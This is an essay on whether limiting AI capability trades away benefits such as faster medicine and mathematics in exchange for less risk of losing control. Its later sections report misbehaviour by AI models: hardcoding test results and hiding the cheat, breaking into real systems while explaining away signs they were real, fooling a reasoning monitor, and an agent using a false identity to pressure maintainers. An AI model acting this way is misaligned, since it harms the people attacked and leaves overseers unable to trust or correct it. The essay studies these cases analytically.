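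The market for software agents in late 2026 shows that Gwern was right about demand. But people working with AI are not yet as useless as they became in advanced chess, where humans and computers play as a team. The best models fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff, so a person who checks and corrects the AI still improves the result on that kind of work.

Barak's account has also held up fairly well. The leading agents run on models that first learned to predict huge amounts of text, rather than learning everything by acting. But his 99.9% figure applies to an earlier generation of models. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which has given models part of their skill at mathematics and programming. Acting has therefore improved learning, as Gwern expected, but it has built on prediction.

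### When people follow the advice

An AI that only gives advice can still change the world, because people act on its advice. Gwern uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, which controls no traffic lights but can jam quiet streets when thousands of drivers follow its directions. A person who checks each answer may not notice such unintended effects, and Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system more. Gwern also cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary of a plan may leave out the very drawback people would care about.

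A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may collapse. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money there. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the AI should make.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI to predict what would happen if it did not exist or if its prediction affected nothing. This removes the AI's influence over its own forecast, but the forecast may turn out wrong once people hear it. The 2026 paper instead has the predictor forecast the effects of publishing each answer. When more than one answer would come true if published, separate software chooses between them using written criteria, such as which answer is least likely to cause harm. Somebody still has to decide which future to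 favour, but people can audit the criteria.

None of this protects people from an owner who wants to steer them. Aguirre expects companies to use AI to tailor persuasion to each person and to make content that each user finds hard to stop watching. He also thinks AI assistants will replace search engines as the place where companies influence what people buy. An AI can do this by serving its owner's goals, even if it has none of its own.

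### Turning a predictor into an agent

A simple program can turn a predictor into an agent. The program queries the predictor for what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds the result back and repeats. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and warn that a user could create it by accident. The 2026 theorem does not prevent it. If Barak is right that prediction supplies most of the intelligence, anyone who has the predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra work.

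LawZero proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail on other copies of itself, to refuse questions that carry too much risk. This works only while the owner keeps the guardrail in place. Aguirre points out that once a company releases a model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safety measures. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough, and also call for security, laws and international treaties. LawZero is itself researching agents that would be built on its predictor and keep the guardrail.

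Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice might also lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. The tool is clever and fast, which makes it one of their most useful resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with the same effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

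Readers objected that a tool given a limited instruction, such as suggesting a plan and then stopping, would do just that. One pointed out that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn it into an agent. He accepted that his argument described a toy case and that nobody yet knew how far it applied to real systems.

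Armstrong's title is stronger than his argument supports. A program can list a plan first without wanting anyone to follow it, just as Google Maps can list the motorway route first without wanting anyone to take it. But a plan to make the program an agent is dangerous if people like it, whatever the program wants. By 2026 developers had turned their chatbots into agents on a large scale without needing a tool to suggest it, because they could see the advantages. Armstrong was right that making the AI an agent is often the most attractive plan. We can't tell from the spread of agents whether a tool would disguise such a plan or push people towards it.

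A Scientist AI that gives probabilities instead of plans could still lead a user to a dangerous plan. The user could list a thousand plans, ask how likely each is to succeed and choose the likeliest. The guardrail would then have to detect that the chosen plan creates a dangerous agent, perhaps after many steps that each look harmless.

### Whether Scientist AI would arrive in time

Bengio and colleagues did not know in 2025 how soon agents would become dangerous, so they planned to work at once on a quick solution, a guardrail made by giving an existing leading model extra training, and a slower one, a Scientist AI trained from scratch. They expected the Scientist AI to be much safer because it would never have learned to imitate people.

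The 2026 paper leaves much of the slow solution unfinished. It specifies what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve but does not give a complete method. The full design also cannot start from an existing language model, because existing models learned from text in which facts and claims were not separated. LawZero would have to prepare an enormous dataset and train a new model on it while other developers improved systems that already work. The paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions but does not report a trained Scientist AI.

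How much a delay matters depends on the use. A Scientist AI that arrived in ten years could still help researchers find medicines. One used as a guardrail has to keep pace with AI agents, because Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Until the full version exists, guardrails will have to be adapted versions of ordinary models, which may share the faults they are meant to catch.

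## How much of the hoped-for benefit needs superintelligence?

If developers stopped at task-limited services, or at an AI that only predicts, people might give up some of the benefits they hope to get from superintelligence. How much depends on what holds progress back now. Smarter AI helps a great deal where researchers lack good ideas, but much less where they have plenty of ideas and are waiting for patients, measurements or money.

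People argue about this question mostly in terms of medicine, because the heads of AI companies often promise cures. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* includes a clip of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying that AI may one day help cure all disease. The news site Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer.

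### The case that medicine lacks other things

Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists. He would rather give millions of human experts better tools than fill a server farm with a million artificial geniuses.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, supplies the medical evidence for this view in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She notes that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020. Yet US regulators approve about as many new drugs each year as they did decades ago. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, rose from about 20% when he fell ill to 21.9% fourteen years later.

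This comparison is weaker than it looks because an increase in findings is not an increase in intelligence. If there are more findings than anyone can read, that might be a reason to want smarter AI. Javorsky's explanation of the other obstacles is more persuasive.

Javorsky's first point is that biology has no short list of rules from which to calculate an answer. She writes that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in graphics chips. But nobody needs to simulate every molecule. AlphaFold learned from protein shapes people had already measured, so it can predict a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds.

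No such measurements exist for most diseases. Hospitals designed their electronic records to help with billing, so the records are a poor guide to what happens inside patients. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, according to Javorsky, and 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people. An AI trained on this literature would learn its mistakes too.

Lack of profit can also keep an effective drug from patients. AI helped researchers discover halicin, an antibiotic they validated in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria do not become resistant, and a company that sells few doses cannot earn back the cost of the trials. A smarter AI could discover more antibiotics, but they could have the same problem.

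The US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion was 1.3% of the $540 billion that Javorsky says private investors planned to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. She argues that the race to build it is drawing money away from medicine. That may be true of venture capital, but investors who gave up on data centres would not necessarily put the money into cancer research.

*The Roadmap Forward* proposes a three-part plan. Funders would first support AI tools that already help, such as programs that predict whether a new compound is toxic, read scans for early signs of cancer or look for new uses for existing drugs. They would also back promising work in cancer medicine, such as CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram immune cells to attack a tumour. Using donor cells instead of each patient's own might cut the cost of CAR-T from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and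 $20,000.

The third part covers ten obstacles that limit any AI, however clever. Javorsky wants researchers to follow large, varied groups of healthy people, publish failed experiments and replace mice with models grown from human tissue. She also wants regulators to approve some drugs conditionally and withdraw them quickly if later trials fail. Her template for collecting data is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for more than 20 years. None of this plan requires superintelligence, though most of it requires money and political effort.

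The AI critic Gary Marcus agreed with much of Javorsky's essay, including its points about incentives and the difficulty of biology. But in *F Cancer* he thought she underrated the need for better AI. He quoted David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that language models are not particularly good at biology and chemistry because they learned human language instead. Marcus wants AI that reasons better about those subjects, which could still fall well short of superintelligence. He expects the biggest near-term gains to come from giving people better tools.

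### Amodei's case for more intelligence

The best-known forecast on the other side is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He borrows the idea from economics that more of one input may not help when another is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence".

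He accepts that these returns are often limited. Cells take time to grow, the necessary data may not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and customs restrict what people may do, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and he doubts that superintelligent ones would do much better without a bigger accelerator. He therefore rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in days.

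But Amodei thinks greater intelligence will, in time, make it possible to get around many of these obstacles. If animal experiments are slow, a clever researcher may find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. If data are missing, she may invent an instrument to collect them. Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

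He gives reasons to think that talent limits these discoveries. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because many such discoveries do not depend on one another, a large population of AI researchers could work on them at once.

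This is a good answer to Javorsky's claim that the world has an oversupply of brilliant scientists. If a handful of people make most of the important discoveries, a million ordinary researchers cannot replace them. The CRISPR example is less convincing than it sounds, because the connection looks easier in hindsight and biologists spent part of those 25 years doing the experiments that showed what CRISPR did.

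Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. Some of this continues existing trends. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, a pace that halves them roughly every 35 years. Javorsky's summary calls cancer mortality "largely flat", which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

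By 2026 Amodei was more apologetic about AI's results so far, though not about his forecast. According to Transformer, he wrote on social media that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

### A drug that takes ten years

A simple calculation shows where Javorsky and Amodei disagree. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with two years for design and eight for trials. The speedup from any improvement is the old total divided by the new one:

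speedup = 10 / (new design time + new trial time)

If a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test in trials, a superintelligence that designs it instantly cuts the total from 10 years to 8, a speedup of 1.25 times. A bounded system that designs it in six months cuts the total to 8.5 years, a speedup of about 1.18 times. The bounded system saves 18 of the 24 months that any designer could save. If trials stay as they are, superintelligence brings the drug to patients only six months sooner than the bounded system does.

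The result changes if the trials get shorter.

| Design time | Trial time | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 6 months | 8 years | 8.5 years | 1.18 |
| None | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 4 years | 4.5 years | 2.2 |
| None | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 6.7 |
| None | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

A bounded designer with four-year trials does much better than a perfect designer with eight-year trials, almost regardless of who shortens the trials. If governments can shorten them by changing the rules, as Javorsky hopes, most of the gain is available without superintelligence. But a capability cap would sacrifice a large benefit if only a superintelligence can find out how to shorten them.

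Amodei's forecast is near the bottom of the table. He thinks a drug that works well could get through the whole process in about a year, and he predicts a tenfold speedup for biology in general. At that speed, the designer's skill also matters more. Instant design is only 6% faster overall than six-month design when trials take eight years, but 50% faster when they take one.

The calculation follows a single drug, so it leaves out how many drugs succeed. If one candidate in ten now survives its trials, and a smarter system chose candidates so well that three in ten survived, patients would get three times as many new drugs even if every trial took as long as before. This is one reason Amodei can accept a fixed delay and still expect rapid progress. Javorsky replies that AI can produce any number of molecules to test, but nobody can produce more patients or tumour samples. That scarcity makes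 choosing the right candidates even more valuable, though choosing them well depends on the biological data that she says are missing.

### Could a smarter system shorten the trials?

Amodei blames much of the length of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a trial needs many patients to distinguish its effect from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many, other things being equal. Regulators also have faster procedures for very effective drugs. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

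Javorsky considers COVID-19 a misleading example. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she points out that people develop symptoms seven to ten days after exposure, so a vaccine trial gives results quickly. Cancer and Alzheimer's disease develop over decades, and most trials have to follow patients for five or six years. The nine-month figure also excludes the more than ten years that scientists had worked on mRNA technology before the pandemic.

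Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues in Transformer's report that a trial measuring whether patients are still free of cancer after five years takes five years, however good the drug is. A better drug reduces the number of patients the trial needs, but not this wait. The argument applies less to a cancer that kills most patients within a year, because doctors would notice a near-cure within months.

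For slow diseases, the best hope for faster trials is a surrogate biomarker, something doctors can measure early, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts how a patient will do later. Javorsky, Amodei and Teslo all want better ones. Javorsky calls this the most valuable technical problem in medicine, because a good biomarker could shorten a trial from a decade to a few years. AI could help find one, but before a trial can rely on it, somebody has to show that it predicts the outcome in patients whose disease has run its course. Javorsky expects this to take at least one full cycle of the disease.

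Existing records can shorten that first wait. Researchers used ordinary machine learning on UK Biobank data to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in people who developed it years later. They could do this because others had started collecting the data two decades earlier. A superintelligence might learn more from the same records, or need fewer of them, but it could not recover measurements that nobody took.

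Ageing is the hardest case and the one where Amodei promises most. To confirm that a treatment doubles the human lifespan, researchers would have to follow people until they reached 150. Amodei says they would need reliable biomarkers of ageing to avoid that wait. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that even measuring the lifespans of other primates cannot practically be done at scale. He also doubts that robots will soon do all the laboratory work, because they still cannot match the human hand.

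### What AI has delivered so far

AlphaFold remains the best example of a narrow system with a large scientific benefit. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body. Researchers had taken about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. The task suited AI unusually well because scientists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with clean examples, everyone agreed what a correct answer looked like, and laboratories knew how to check one. Javorsky credits the data as much as the AI.

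Turning a predicted structure into a medicine takes many more steps, and AI can help with those too. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI both to identify the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, so the AI contributed a hypothesis about the disease as well as faster chemistry. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that identifying the drug candidate took 18 months, and that 30 months passed between the start of the search for a target protein and the end of the first human safety tests.

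In the next trial, 54 patients took one of three doses of rentosertib and 17 took a placebo. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start. That is encouraging, but the group was small and the trial covered only a small part of a long illness.

Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that the trial will last 52 weeks and include 320 patients. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, said the company takes 9 to 18 months to find a candidate, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". So far rentosertib looks much like the case in the second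 row of the table, with fast design followed by trials of ordinary length. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has yet reached the market.

Mathematics has moved much faster. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. After decades of only slight improvements, many computer scientists assumed that no method could do substantially better, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute the assumption with a method that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. They also refute a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

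Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but skips the work for entries that aren't needed. Claude built on a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which in turn uses an identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The main ingredient had been in print for more than 40 years, but the idea of how to use it was missing. This is better evidence than Amodei's own CRISPR example for his claim about discoveries that could have come earlier.

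The practical benefit is tiny for now. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the steps even if the new method had no extra overhead. The method matters because it shows that faster methods exist for a whole family of problems.

A more famous result followed on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had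 recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

A person still played a large part. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). People's understanding of the proof has also lagged behind the proof itself. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, AI brought the answer forward by months rather than decades.

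### Fields that wait for ideas and fields that wait for the world

The same formula applies to the ten-year drug and the Riemann hypothesis. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and AI makes that thinking instant, the project can go at most 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. Thinking takes up 20% of the drug project's time, so the limit is 1.25 times as fast. For a project that is 99% thinking, the limit is 100 times as fast. Mathematicians need no patients or particle accelerators, and a computer can check their finished proofs, so their work is close to the 99% case.

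The split can occur within a single subject. In the podcast, Javorsky agreed that AI could greatly speed up physics because physicists know the basic rules. But Amodei's accelerator example shows that progress in parts of physics has to wait for data, just as it does in medicine.

| Work | What mainly sets the pace | What much smarter AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and algorithms | Ideas | A great deal |
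| New research tools in biology | Ideas, then experiments | Possibly a great deal |
| Particle physics | Data from accelerators | Little until someone builds a bigger one |
| Drugs for slow diseases | Years of following patients | Little, unless early measurements can replace the wait |
| New antibiotics | Money for trials | Little, unless someone changes how companies earn it |

Superintelligence therefore promises the most in fields where less capable AI has already achieved the most. The models that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and refute the 3SUM hypothesis date from a time when the best public systems still did worse work than a good employee at Epoch. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Solving famous problems is also only a small part of what people hope AI will do. They also hope, for example, that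 it will help treat lung disease.

But the maths results do not show that narrow systems are enough. Javorsky's examples in medicine are mostly specialised models that small companies or universities built from carefully prepared data. Claude is a general model, and its developer is trying to make it more capable. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would have permitted AlphaFold and might have permitted rentosertib, but would probably have prevented Claude's work on 3SUM. A rule that allowed general models up to the level of late 2026 would have permitted all three.

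Amodei's larger forecast needs more than either rule would allow. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out and invents new methods. He says the most common mistake about AI in biology is to picture it as a tool for analysing data. Millions of copies would work without constant supervision, at 10 to 100 times human speed. A scientist with good tools could still choose each experiment, but would lose much of that speed. In Aguirre's terms, the biggest loss might come from limiting the AIs' autonomy and numbers, even if each could be as clever as the best human biologist.

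Amodei says much less about minds far beyond the human level. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic complains that Amodei seems to imagine a million AIs only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and gives no reason why progress would stop there. In a footnote the critic quotes, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. If he is right, the world could forgo AI far beyond the human level and lose little of the benefit he describes.

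That would not make his version cautious. A million experts at such speeds already fit Bostrom's descriptions of speed and collective superintelligence. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is the same powerful AI he described in the earlier essay. By his account, the largest benefits and the most serious dangers begin at the same level of capability.

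## Does limiting capability make loss of control less likely?

If Amodei is right about where the dangers begin, a capability limit low enough to avoid them may also rule out large benefits. Many supporters of bounded systems think the danger of losing control justifies that sacrifice. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. These supporters expect less capable systems to be easier to control. Whether they are right depends on why an AI would resist people and how capable it would have to be to succeed.

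### Why weaker systems should be easier to control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that they will seek power even if their makers never intended it, because money, computers and protection from being switched off would help them achieve almost any goal. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised this to more than 10% a year later.

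His report contains an argument for limiting capability, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can more easily predict what a weaker system will do, and correct it when it misbehaves.
2. A weaker system is worse at gaining power, keeping it and using it.
3. Because an attempt to seize power would probably fail, a weaker system has more reason to cooperate and to make do with what people give it.
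4. When it does misbehave, people are more likely to survive the damage and can learn from it before they build something stronger.

Carlsmith explains the third step with the example of a contractor called Bob. Bob and his employer each want money for themselves. The arrangement works because the employer pays Bob, keeps him away from the company bank account and could probably catch him if he stole. Even if Bob's motives stayed the same, he might get into the account if he were a better hacker, and he would have less reason to be honest if he were better at avoiding detection.

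So a limit on capability makes a system behave better without giving it better goals. If someone later removes the limit, the system may find that cooperating no longer serves its goals. The third step also assumes that a weak system judges its own chances correctly. A system that overrates its chances may try to seize power and fail, which is useful to people if they notice the attempt and it does little harm.

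### Specialists that are dangerous anyway

Limiting the range of a system's skills could also make loss of control less likely. Carlsmith thinks that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. But some narrow skills are dangerous by themselves. A system that is good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread so widely that nobody could find every copy. A scientific system could design a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons could use them.

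A developer who relies on narrowness for safety has to choose which skills to leave out, then make sure the system does not learn them later. The second task is easier if the system stops learning before its release, as in Drexler's model. Even then, well-coordinated specialists may act like a single general agent, a worry Carlsmith shares with Ngo.

He also doubts that a method that works only on limited systems will be useful for long, because developers have strong incentives to build more capable ones. People might hope to use the limited systems to work out how to control stronger ones, but those systems might not find an answer either. People might then build slightly stronger systems to look for one, and repeat this until they built a system they could not control.

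### Learning from early failures

Carlsmith calls early, visible misbehaviour a "warning shot". Weak systems should produce more of these, because they are bad at predicting what people will catch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results instead of solving them. Users complained, and some reported that it then hid the cheating code in other files, though not well enough to fool them.

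Warning shots may not be enough, though. If developers penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A more capable model can also better predict what its testers are looking for, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer while the underlying fault remains. Carlsmith also expects some developers to continue even when everyone knows about the problem, and compares this with climate change, where decades of scientific agreement did not stop emissions from rising. A capability cap would help with some of this by keeping AI at a level where people can still see the faults and giving them more time to find real fixes.

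Soares thinks that early failures will teach people less than Carlsmith hopes. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more, partly because he expects AI abilities to jump. For example, an AI that works out 90% of a design for microscopic machines does not get machines with 90% of the effect. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

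Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved over many years. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought it plausible that making a model ten times larger could produce a big jump in the quality of its thinking.

If Soares is right, experience with limited systems is poor preparation for controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to stop at limited systems rather than use them as a stepping stone, because a small step past the tested level might bring a large increase in danger. For the same reason, a cap on capability would need a wide safety margin.

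### Where the danger begins

Yudkowsky and Soares are best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but on their view even a cap just below superintelligence would be too high. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* distinguishes "superhuman" AI, which is better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems, from superintelligence, which no group of people could compete with in any field that matters. They think people would certainly lose to a superintelligence, but they call that level "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, and the takeover story in their book starts with an AI only slightly smarter than people.

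The systems Carlsmith considers dangerous do not have to be superintelligent, or even AGI. He has not come across a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. One reason is that the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the opposition as well as the attacker. A system that could overwhelm the computer security of 2021 might fail against better defences, some of them run by other AI systems. A system that outperforms every individual may still lose to a well-equipped organisation. The dangerous level of capability therefore changes as the world does, and a cap that was safe when governments set it could become too high or needlessly low.

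Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human ratings. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. That November, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

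Two months earlier, Christiano (2026) had estimated a lower risk in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Those figures allowed for the chance that developers slow down, while the coin-flip estimate assumes that they do not. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave only a rough size for the risk over the next year, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He presents all these numbers as personal judgements, not model outputs.

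It is unclear whether Christiano's forecast is about AI below superintelligence. In his account, AI first takes over AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion like the one Good described, with more progress in algorithms in six months than in nearly a decade before. He expects this to produce superintelligence, and told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. People would lose control at some point during this process, but he does not say that this would happen before the systems became superintelligent.

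The forecast still matters for where to set a cap. AI could automate AI research without being superintelligent, and on Christiano's account it could then produce superintelligence within months. A cap that forbids only superintelligence would allow such AI, so a safer cap would also have to account for what a system can build.

Christiano's advice comes close to a temporary cap on AI capability at the level of late 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately, which he described as "not training GPT-7". He wants this because he thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that companies and governments could not yet stop it in time. During the slowdown, he wants them to build better ways of slowing down later.

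He has also described how people could lose control even if no single AI system were superhuman. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating so much work to 100 billion AI workers that they could no longer take it back.

### Four break-ins by limited systems

The AI systems of 2026 already provide some evidence about controlling AI short of superintelligence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

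Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed what the testers told them, but after a closer look it blamed two faults. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. One research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make this less believable, it became more likely to mention possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

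Supporters of bounded systems can point out that the harm was limited and that people learned from it. Each model worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no wider goals or attempts to hide what had happened. The company notified the victims, added new tests and strengthened its monitoring. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument in practice. However, Anthropic could not find a single cause of the fault and does not know how well the simulated result applies to the real world.

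The incidents fit the first step less well. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated such serious misbehaviour, and it discovered the break-ins only by searching its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three in July. In August the company found a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, but it failed to flag the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour.

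People therefore survived these failures without being able to predict them or stop them promptly. The damage was limited despite the slow response, partly because the models were not trying to escape. A system with goals of its own could have used those months to hide or spread.

People also cannot count on today's models to be open about what they do. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of a case from a UK AI Security Institute test that Anthropic's assessment does not cover. When human maintainers of a software project stood in its way, a Claude agent tried to hide what it had done and used a false identity to pressure them. The agent was far from superintelligent, but it already showed some of the behavior that Carlsmith fears in stronger systems.

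### Limiting access and knowledge instead

Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet. That suggests limiting what an AI can reach, however clever it is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes this case in general form. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, splits an AI's effect on the world into three parts:

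effect = *I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*

*I* is intelligence, *K* is useful knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the system is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. Intelligence appears in only one term, while control appears in all three, so a system with no control has no effect however intelligent it is, and one with a great deal of control can do damage without being intelligent at all. The formula summarizes Luuk's view, so it isn't evidence for that view.

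He argues that Archimedes, though perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of later centuries. A superintelligence, in his view, would also start with only the knowledge of its time. To learn more about the physical world, it would have to run experiments, which take time.

Luuk tests this with a simulation in which an agent makes progress by testing ideas. With probability *β*, his measure of intelligence, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. Every test takes the same time for every agent. If a smart agent has intelligence *H* and an ordinary one has *L*, the smart one finds its next useful idea faster by a factor of

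speedup = (*H* + (1 − *H*)*r*) / (*L* + (1 − *L*)*r*)

In Luuk's main example, *H* is 1, so the smart agent always picks the best idea, and *L* is 0.1.

| Share of ideas that are useful | Speedup from intelligence |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 1.8 |
| One in ten | 5.3 |
| One in a hundred | 9.2 |
| Almost none | Close to 10 |

Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speedup cannot exceed *H* / *L*, which is ten here. The smart agent still has to wait for its tests. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, the perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

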